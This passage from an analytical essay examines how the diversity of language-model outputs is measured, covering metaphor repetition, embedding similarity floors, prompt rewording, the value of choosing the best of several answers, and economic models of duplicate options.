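The last three rows differ mainly because of 132 responses that offer a menu of metaphors. These menus all come from five of the fifteen models and contain about half of all the vehicles recorded. A menu that lists a river, a sculptor, a thief and a candle adds one river and three other vehicles to the total. Such menus lower the river's share from 80.5 per cent of responses to 49.1 per cent of recorded vehicles. The effective number falls from 6.23 to 2.6 if we count only the first metaphor in each menu, and to 1.86 if we leave the menus out. The figure of 6.23 is reasonable for someone who will read whole menus and can pick any item, while 1.86 describes responses that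 give a single metaphor.

Of the 617 responses that commit to one metaphor, 85.1 per cent use the river, and the rest are split among ten other metaphors. The effective number of 1.86 is therefore not evidence of two clusters.

The embedding methods instead count dense regions among the vectors, and two river metaphors can fall into different regions if they make different points. The labels record 49 distinct points about time under the river alone, such as that no moment can be kept. Across the twelve topics, the mixture model found 22 to 41 groups, HDBSCAN 6 to 17 and the nearest-neighbour network 4 to 23. HDBSCAN's result depends heavily on the minimum group size. The median over the topics was 32.5 groups with a minimum of 5, and 4 groups with a minimum of 50. On the original group's responses, some coarse settings of HDBSCAN and the nearest-neighbour network did return exactly two groups.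 The mixture model found 42 or 44, depending on how many dimensions of the embeddings it used.

All three methods suggest that the two clusters are an artefact of the plot, which discards most of the variation. In the original group's shared data, two dimensions hold only 18 to 19 per cent of the variance. But the methods don't agree closely enough to establish a different number of clusters.

Labels have this problem too, because someone has to decide what counts as a separate vehicle. Schaeffer and colleagues kept "ocean" and "tide" apart from "river", and they note that merging them would change the effective number. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) ranks vehicles by frequency and gives "Time is a current that flows around us constantly" as an example of the second most frequent one. If the most frequent vehicle was a river, many readers would count the two as one metaphor.

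### Other topics

Time is among the more repetitive of the twelve topics. For each topic, Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 responses by their core idea. The table compares these labels with the average cosine distance over all 750 responses.

| Topic | Average distance | Share of the most common idea | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| change | 0.284 | 72% | 1.57 |
| time | 0.301 | 68% | 1.63 |
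| hope | 0.322 | 24% | 4.42 |
| travel | 0.351 | 42% | 2.95 |
| nature | 0.400 | 23% | 4.90 |
| food | 0.431 | 24% | 4.33 |

A result for time therefore can't be generalized to all open-ended requests. The table also shows that the average distance between metaphors only loosely tracks the number of ideas. Metaphors about travel are further apart on average than metaphors about hope, yet they contain fewer ideas according to the labels. Across all twelve topics, the rank correlation between average distance and the effective number of ideas is 0.69.

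### How similar different ideas already are

The more important dispute is about the similarity scores. Random pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of them answer different requests, so they lack even the similarity that comes from answering the same one. One such pair combines a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. A threshold of 0.8 looks strict when compared with the scores of such pairs.

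Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured this same-prompt floor by comparing responses that answer one request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They used the original group's responses and embedding model, and identified different ideas in two ways. For 50 requests, they clustered the embeddings and compared responses from different clusters. This method is partly circular, since the clusters depend on the similarities being measured. For 15 requests, they had Claude Fable 5 sort 100 responses by core idea from the text alone, then compared responses with different ideas.

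| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request and same model, as reported by Jiang and colleagues | – | 81% | 61.2% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2. These pairs still passed 0.8 about twice as often as pairs from different clusters and three times as often as pairs with different labelled ideas.

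Those ratios understate what survives. Let w be the share of same-model pairs that express the same idea, and f the share of different-idea pairs above 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair passes the threshold, the total can't exceed w + (1 − w)f. Since the total is 0.612,

w ≥ (0.612 − f) / (1 − f)

At least 52 per cent of the pairs express the same idea if f = 0.20, and at least 43 per cent do if f = 0.32. So if either floor applies to these pairs, two responses from one model repeat an idea roughly half the time or more.

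The main weakness of this estimate is that the floor pools responses from 43 models, so it probably comes mostly from pairs written by two different models. Two responses from the same model may share a style that makes different ideas measure as more similar, which would raise f and lower the minimum. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style made almost no difference between responses to unrelated requests, where the median similarity was 0.111 for pairs from one model and 0.109 for pairs from two. Style may matter more when the responses share a topic.

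There is no single floor to subtract either, because the typical similarity between different labelled ideas ranged from 0.33 to 0.81 across requests. An average above 0.8 is normal for a list of different ideas when the request is at the top of that range, but would indicate heavy repetition when it is at the bottom. An average over 100 requests mixes the two situations.

### No comparison with people

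Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform. Testing whether models give a narrower range of answers than people do would require people's answers to the same requests, and neither group has a usable set. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they didn't use it as a baseline.

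Comparing the model with people matters particularly for this example because people have likened time to a river since antiquity. A model that does so 80 per cent of the time might have lost variety in training, or it might be reproducing the habits of the people who wrote its training data. The lists are repetitive either way, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether a group of people would produce a less repetitive list.

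### Asking for a better metaphor

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p to see whether a different sampling method would restore variety. Because most pairs remained similar, they concluded that preserving diversity requires "more generalizable solutions" in training. As Schaeffer and colleagues argue, the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence for that conclusion because it doesn't test other remedies, such as changing the prompt. They also reanalysed the human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and found no sign that the method increases diversity.

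They then tested five rewordings of the prompt on the same twelve topics and fifteen models. The one that worked best by most measures began by calling the model "a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery that avoids clichés".

| Measure, averaged over topics | Plain prompt | Poet prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within one model's responses | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank over all models' responses | 43.7 | 120.2 |
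| Share of the most common idea, among sorted responses | 48% | 34% |
| Responses outside every retained idea | 20% | 39–45% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

(The 39–45 per cent covers both the poet prompt and another rewording, which asked the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose.)

Effective rank estimates the number of directions in which embeddings spread out around their average. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of an entropy, but the entropy is calculated from the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. These are scaled to add up to 1, so effective rank ignores how far the embeddings spread. Many slight rewordings of one idea can therefore have a high effective rank if they vary in many directions. By this measure, time was the second most diverse topic within models, even though the river metaphor dominated. The rise from 17.4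 to 28.9 is therefore poor evidence of new ideas.

The effective number of ideas rose by only 0.65, which was not statistically significant. The smallest p-value in four tests of changes in the number of ideas was 0.39. But the procedure could hardly have found a large increase, because it kept only ideas that occurred in at least ten of the 100 labelled responses. At most eight ideas can be kept if 20 responses contain none of them, and at most six if 40 do. If the poet prompt produced thirty metaphors that each occurred once, none would be counted.

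The experiment leaves open whether the prompt produced more ideas or only more unusual wording. The most common idea did become less dominant, which is a gain if the new metaphors are good, but the researchers didn't measure quality. Their case against a training-based remedy also relies partly on embedding measures, although they argue elsewhere that such measures don't establish how many ideas there are.

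### Near in embedding, apart in wording

Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 responses per model to each. They took up the point about same-prompt similarity by comparing responses from different models with responses from one model to the same request. Their score for the similarity of different models is

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

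where D_intra is the average distance between responses from one model, D_inter the distance between responses from different models, and D_random the distance between random pairs from all requests and models. A value of 1 means that responses from two models are as close as responses from one, and 0 means that they are no closer than random pairs.

| Measure | D_intra | D_inter | D_random | N |
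|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole response | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The difference in openings is convincing, because two models open their responses almost as differently as random pairs do. The high embedding score needs more caution, because D_random again comes mostly from unrelated requests. If different ideas in response to one request had a distance of 0.30, as the floor of 0.70 suggests, replacing the D_random of 0.895 with 0.30 would lower N from 0.905 to 0.62. This calculation is only an illustration, because the floor comes from another embedding model. By a simple ratio, embeddings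 even separate the models more than BLEU does, since responses from different models are 1.74 times as far apart as responses from one model by embedding, and 1.12 times by BLEU.

### Whether models are becoming more alike

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model gave one answer to each of the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and to each of ten prompts from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object. The researchers grouped the models into nine successive release periods and measured the cosine distance between responses from different providers' models.

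The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. To keep providers with many models from dominating the trend, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period. The distance fell every time, so the direction of the trend doesn't depend on a few models.

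It is less clear that the ideas converged. For the Alternate Uses Task, Patel and colleagues computed one embedding for each complete list of uses. If such an embedding behaves like an average of the individual uses, the formula for averaged sets applies. If any two uses had a similarity of 0.4, two lists with no uses in common would be 0.23 apart with five uses each and 0.13 apart with ten. Doubling the length of the lists could therefore reduce the distance by as much as Patel and colleagues observed. They don't report whether the lists grew longer, and they leave a check on response length to future work.

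Having only one response per model also hides the source of any fall. For embeddings of length 1, the expected distance between a response from model A and one from model B is

D(A, B) = ½D(A) + ½D(B) + ½|μ_A − μ_B|²

where D(A) and D(B) are the average distances within each model's own responses, and μ_A and μ_B are the models' average embeddings. The distance can fall because the averages move closer, or because each model repeats itself more while the averages stay where they were. In the 18-model comparison, variation within models accounts for 0.101 of the average distance of 0.176 between models, or more than half. To separate the two causes, researchers need several responses from each model.

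Qiu and colleagues had at least 30. They compared releases from 2024, 2025 and 2026 in five model families, using 25 measures of content and form. Responses from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Responses from different models grew further apart on 14 of 21, although their whole-response embeddings moved closer, as in Patel and colleagues' results. Only four of the 25 measures compare content, so at least ten of those 14 concern vocabulary, grammar, layout or style. Readers don't get more ideas when models differ more in their headings and greetings. The rise in self-repetition is more relevant to someone who draws ten responses from one model, but the 17 measures that show it also mix content with form.

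## What the number means for someone who must choose

A reader who wants one good metaphor has no direct use for an effective number. She cares about the likely quality of the best item on the list, and repetition matters to her because it lowers that quality.

### The best of ten and the best of four

Suppose the librarian will adopt one proposal and can recognise the best one when she reads it. Suppose also that paraphrases have equal value, and that the values of different answers are independent and follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). A proposal picked at random is then worth 0 on average. The best of several different answers is worth more on average, but each additional answer raises that average by less than the one before.

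| Different answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average value of the best | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

If a typical proposal would bring 100 extra visits a month, with a standard deviation of 40, the best of ten different proposals would bring about 162 and the best of four about 141. The library's list of ten contains only four different answers if Thursdays count as later evenings. Because the other six are repetitions, the librarian's best option would bring about 20 fewer visits a month, which is a third of the 62 that the best of ten different proposals would add over a typical one.

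Duplicates do more harm when most proposals are mediocre and a few are excellent. If quality follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, the best of ten proposals beats the average by 1.93 standard deviations and the best of four by 1.08. Having only four distinct proposals among ten therefore loses 44 per cent of the gain.

Different answers can also rise and fall in value together. Any plan to attract visitors does badly if the building closes for repairs. If every pair of values has correlation r, each value is the sum of a part that all ten share and a part of its own. Choosing can't improve the shared part, and the other part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r), so the best of ten is worth

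1.54 · √(1 − r)

With r = 0.7 this is 0.84, about the same as the best of three independent answers. A cosine similarity of 0.7 does not justify setting r to 0.7, because similar texts may differ in value. "Open later" and "do not open later" may have nearly the same embedding, even though one is a good idea exactly when the other is a bad one.

The gain also depends on the chooser's judgment. If her ratings correlate at 0.6 with true value, she gains 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92 from ten different answers, less than a perfect judge gains from four. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) likewise stresses that selection by a program depends critically on the quality of the model that scores the outputs.

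### Reading all of the list or part of it

Someone who reads the whole list needs the number of distinct answers, because she will see the story hour whether it appears once or five times. If she reads only a few items picked at random, frequency matters, because she is more likely to see common answers than rare ones.

The table gives the average value of the best proposal the librarian reads from the library's list, from a more even list of four answers, and from a list of ten different answers.

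| Proposals read | Groups of 6, 2, 1, 1 | Groups of 3, 3, 2, 2 | Ten different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.54 |

The two lists with four answers are equally good for a patient reader, but the even list is better for anyone who stops early. The Hill number of order 0 is 4 for both lists, which is right for the last row. The Hill number of order 2, D₂, is the right one for someone who reads just two fresh outputs from a model. The chance that the outputs differ is 1 − 1/D₂, so the better one is worth 0.56 × (1 − 1/D₂) on average.

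Reading also takes time. The tenth different answer adds only about 0.05 to the value of the best, which may not be worth a minute of reading. A tenth paraphrase takes just as long to read and, on these assumptions, adds nothing.

### The same loss in bits

Information theory measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The librarian needs log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits to name one of ten strings, but at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits to name one of four answers. She needs the full 2 bits only if she is equally likely to want each answer.

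If somebody picks one of the ten proposals at random, it takes 3.32 bits to identify which one they picked. Only 1.57 of those bits identify the answer, given shares of 0.6 for later evenings and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 for the other three answers. That is less than the 2 bits for four equally common answers, because the pick will usually be later evenings. The other 1.75 bits, more than half the total, identify only the wording and have no bearing on what the library does.

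Researchers use a related quantity to measure how far selection changes a model's behaviour. In best-of-n selection, a program draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the resulting probabilities q with the model's original probabilities p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p), summed over all outputs

The divergence is 0 if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours outputs that the model rarely gives. A widely used formula for the divergence of best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, suppose that every output has its own score and a negligible probability, and let u be an output's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The model's outputs are spread evenly over the ranks. The best of n has density n·u^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 outputs must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n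 − 1)) over the selected outputs, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula. For ten outputs, the divergence is 1.40 nats, or 2.02 bits.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, not its exact value as is commonly claimed. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n selection returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence therefore stays below ln 2, or 0.69, for every n, while the formula gives 3.62 at n = 100 and grows without limit. More draws help little once the better output is almost certain to be among them.

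The formula is nearly exact when outputs seldom repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula differs from the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is about 0.002 nats for ten draws and δ = 1/100,000. Long texts easily meet this condition, so when each distinct string counts as a different output, selection appears to use almost the full 1.40 nats.

But that assumes every string has its own score. A librarian who cares only about the proposal gives all paraphrases of it the same score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, defines best-of-n selection to break ties at random. Selection then leaves the relative frequencies of a proposal's paraphrases unchanged, so only the change in answers contributes to the divergence. Suppose the model gives the four answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the most common answer, later evenings,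 is best, the divergence of best-of-ten selection is only 0.51, because the model already gave that answer most of the time. If abolishing fines is best and the more common answers are worse, the divergence is 1.34, close to the bound.

According to Mroueh and Nitsure's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, the most a chooser can gain in score scales with the square root of the divergence, D, provided that extreme scores are no more common than a normal distribution allows. For standard normal scores, the limit is √(2D). A divergence of 1.40 therefore allows a gain of at most 1.67, slightly more than the 1.54 gained by choosing the best of ten different answers.

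### Red buses and blue buses

Economists faced the problem of duplicates long before language models existed. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its worth. If so, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, a principle called independence from irrelevant alternatives.

The economist Gérard Debreu objected a year later with an example now known as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Blavatskyy (2023) states it with a car and a blue bus. Adding a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one should leave the probability of taking the car unchanged and halve the probability of taking the blue bus. If the car and the blue bus were equally attractive, the correct probabilities would be 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. Luce's rule instead gives each option 1/3, so adding a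 bus that differs only in color wrongly lowers the probability of taking the car.

Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, a set of lecture slides on transport, uses the same example to introduce a remedy. The nested logit model puts both buses in one group, or nest. A parameter μ describes how closely options in a nest resemble each other, from 1 for no special resemblance to infinity for perfect duplicates. With equally attractive options, the probability of taking the car is

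1 / (1 + 2^(1/μ))

The two buses count as 2^(1/μ) options, which is 2 when μ = 1 and approaches 1 as μ grows. This is another effective number, and researchers can estimate μ from what people choose rather than from how similar the texts are.

If the librarian finds all four answers equally attractive but picks one of the ten texts at random, she will adopt later evenings 60 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. In a vote, duplicates can instead reduce an answer's chance of winning. Suppose six board members favour later evenings but vote for six different wordings, while three vote for the homework club. The homework club wins. Grouping the proposals before the vote would reverse the result.

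### Whether a similar option adds freedom

Luce's rule describes what people choose. Economists separately debate how much freedom of choice a set of options gives a person, whatever she chooses. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) show that counting the options is the only way to rank such sets that satisfies three plausible axioms, though they call this principle naive.

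Under the axioms, all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, and adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank. The first axiom makes {car} equal to {red bus}. Adding a blue bus to both sets then makes {car, blue bus} equal to {red bus, blue bus}, by the third axiom. Someone who can choose only the colour of her bus therefore counts as no less free than someone who can choose between a car and a bus. Repeating such steps makes all sets of the same size equal, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

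Most people would reject the third axiom here, because it ignores how similar the new option is to the old ones. In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu themselves offer a rule that takes similarity into account. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) explains how it works. The rule treats any two options as either similar or not, divides each set into the fewest possible groups whose members are all similar to one another, and ranks sets by the number of groups. Adding a blue bus to a set that contains only a red bus leaves the number at one, while adding it to a set that contains only a car raises the number to two.

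The rule also works well for the closing times. If times half an hour or less apart are similar, 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00 need two groups. The 8:30 proposal can go with either neighbour, but there are two groups either way. The seven times from 7:00 to 10:00 need four groups, whatever order the program reads them in. Finding the smallest number can take a lot of computation for a long list, though not for ten items. Bossert and colleagues use the number only to rank sets, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as much diversity as a 2.

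Bossert and colleagues account for degrees of similarity by adding up distances. Their procedure removes one of the two closest options, records the distance between them, and repeats until one option is left. If the library's four main answers are at a distance of 1 from one another, and the Thursday proposal is at 0.5 from later evenings, the total is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.5. This is halfway between the total for four wholly different answers (3) and the total for five (4).

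These rules have two weaknesses for a chooser. First, Bossert and colleagues base similarity on objective judgment or social norms, not on the chooser's own opinion. A person who hates red would disagree about the buses, and the librarian's purpose decides whether Thursdays are a separate answer. Second, the results depend on how distance is extended from pairs to sets. In *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, van Hees (2004) examined several ways of measuring the distance between an option and a set, and found that under each of them no ranking could meet all the conditions, which is called an impossibility result.

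Bossert and colleagues also distinguish diversity from desirability. A political coalition may prefer a new member who agrees with the others, because agreement makes the group more effective. Similarly, a more diverse list isn't necessarily a better one.

### When a duplicate is worth having

Drafts of one idea often differ in value, although the calculations so far assume that they don't. Ten emails that ask for the same refund can differ in clarity and tact, and one may get the money when another doesn't. For someone who already knows what to ask for, execution matters more than the idea. Suppose the values of any two drafts of the same idea have correlation r. The best of ten drafts is then worth 1.54 · √(1 − r). When r is 0.55, this equals the value of the best of four different ideas with one draft each. When r is lower, ten drafts of one idea are the better list.

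Sometimes a person is choosing between wordings. Someone who needs a slogan for the library's evening opening has already settled on the proposal and wants ten ways to phrase it. A count of distinct proposals would score her list as 1, so she needs a measure of differences in wording, or a judge instructed to treat each new phrase or rhythm as a new answer.

Repetition can also indicate how confident the model is. When a question has only one right answer, a program can take the model's most common answer. Karouzos and colleagues use a majority vote over sixteen outputs as one of their ways to score models. Voting helps only if the answer the model gives most often is usually correct. Suppose a model gives the right year for the library's opening 60 per cent of the time and one particular wrong year otherwise. The most common answer among eleven independent outputs is then right 75 per cent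 of the time. If the model gives the right year only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right just 25 per cent of the time.

Someone choosing among outputs loses this evidence if she discards duplicates before counting them, so she should group the outputs but keep the group sizes. For proposals, though, a group's size is weak evidence of merit. If six outputs suggest staying open later in the evening, many libraries may have tried it, or it may just be the first idea anyone, including the librarian, would suggest.

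### Counting only what is good enough

Absurd proposals also raise a count of answers. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang and colleagues combine the count with a measure of quality. They imagine a user who reads outputs in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, which they set at 0.8. An output that repeats an earlier answer has no value. A new one has a quality uᵢ from 1 to 10, which comes from a model trained to predict human preferences. For k outputs the measure is

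utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i − 1) · uᵢ, summed over the new outputs

The fraction in front makes the maximum score 10. If all the library's proposals had a quality of 10 and Thursdays counted as a separate answer, the list would score 4.24 in its printed order and 7.53 if the five different answers came first. Ten paraphrases of one answer would score 2.24. The measure thus favors lists that put different answers early, as an impatient reader would.

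Taking quality into account changes the ranking of models. The smallest Llama model gave the most distinct answers of the twenty models but came fifteenth on utility, with 2.81. The smallest Gemma model came first on utility with 4.63, ahead of GPT-4o with 3.27 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 2.36. The model that rated quality was built on Gemma 2, which may have helped the Gemma models.

When Zhang and colleagues varied p, the larger open models did better for a user who reads a single output, but their utility fell faster as the user became more patient, because their later outputs repeated earlier ones. Utility adds up the value of each new output, which suits a librarian who might adopt several proposals. If she will adopt only one, a new proposal of quality 5 is no use once she has seen one of quality 8.

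*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on human preferences leaves users with fewer good options. It compares versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 trained only to imitate example answers with versions also trained on judgments of which answers are better. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended programming tasks. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on every input. These checks required no classifier or judge, but for 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1-mini rated quality and similarity.

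The table gives the change that came with preference training, in standard deviations.

| | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity that takes quality into account | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity of wording | −0.83 | +1.48 |
| Diversity by embeddings (programs) or judge (stories), ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |

Preference training made programs less varied in wording but increased the variety of acceptable results. Duplicates became more common among acceptable programs, but there were so many more acceptable programs that the number of different kinds still rose. As a hypothetical example, a user is better off with 24 acceptable programs of 14 kinds than with 10 acceptable programs of 9 kinds.

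The scores don't directly tell a chooser how many options there are. One version divides the number of different working programs by the total, which is what a chooser wants. Shypula and colleagues adopt the other version to compare sets of different sizes. It averages over pairs of programs and counts a working program and a failed one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program and sixteen failures would therefore score 0.52, although they offer only one option.

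For stories, the score is the product of the two stories' qualities and their dissimilarity. Two stories of quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32, while two of quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 score 0.20. The bottom row shows that the judge found stories more alike after preference training, but their quality improved enough to raise the score.

The results for Karouzos and colleagues' newer models allow a rough estimate of whether the gain in quality outweighs the loss of diversity. Across 15 tasks, the effective number of outputs in sixteen, measured by the Vendi score, fell from about 3.4 before post-training to about 1.8 after it. On story prompts it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language-model judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the raw model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. If quality is normally distributed with the same spread in both models, a 97 per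 cent win rate means that the average story improved by about 2.7 standard deviations. The best of sixteen independent stories from the raw model would exceed that model's average by only about 1.8 standard deviations. A reader who shares the judge's preferences should therefore do better with a single story from the post-trained model than with the best of sixteen from the raw one. A reader with different preferences may do worse with the post-trained model, because fewer of its stories will depart from what the judge prefers.

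On school arithmetic, the better choice of model depends on whether the user can check the outputs. The raw model solved 56 per cent of problems at the first attempt, and the version trained to reason before answering solved 93 per cent. Given sixteen attempts, all the models found a correct answer at least once on 94 to 97 per cent of problems. A user with a reliable way to check answers would therefore do about as well with sixteen varied attempts from the raw model as with sixteen from the reasoning model, but a user without one is better off with the reasoning model, even though its outputs are more repetitive.

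### More methods at equal size

All these comparisons between models mix variety with quality. In an experiment on mathematical problems, Lee and colleagues varied only the number of approaches. For each problem, they took several distinct plans that can lead to the correct answer and had a model attempt the problem several times with each. They grouped the attempts into sets of equal size that covered different numbers of plans, with the same number of attempts from each plan in a set. On average, a single attempt was equally likely to be right in every set.

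In tests with two open models of 3 billion parameters and with GPT-4o-mini, sets of solutions that covered more approaches gave better results. The tests compared three ways of using a set: taking the most common final answer, letting a scoring model pick one solution, and checking whether at least one solution was correct.

Suppose one approach succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a problem and another 10 per cent of the time, and we don't know which is which. If we pick one approach at random and use it twice, we get at least one correct answer 59 per cent of the time. If we use each approach once, the figure is 91 per cent. In both cases, each attempt succeeds half the time on average. In general, if the success rates are a and b, using both approaches raises the chance of at least one correct answer by (a − b)²/2, which is zero when the rates are equal. Two attempts with the same approach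 tend to fail together, which is the correlation r from the librarian's calculation in another form.

That advantage depends on average quality staying equal. Lee and colleagues also trained a model to look for several approaches, and its accuracy improved mainly on problems where it could carry out the alternatives. If one approach succeeds half the time and the only alternative never works, at least one of two independent attempts with the good approach succeeds 75 per cent of the time, but one attempt with each succeeds only 50 per cent of the time. Trying both raises the count of approaches but lowers the chance that the chooser has a correct answer to pick.
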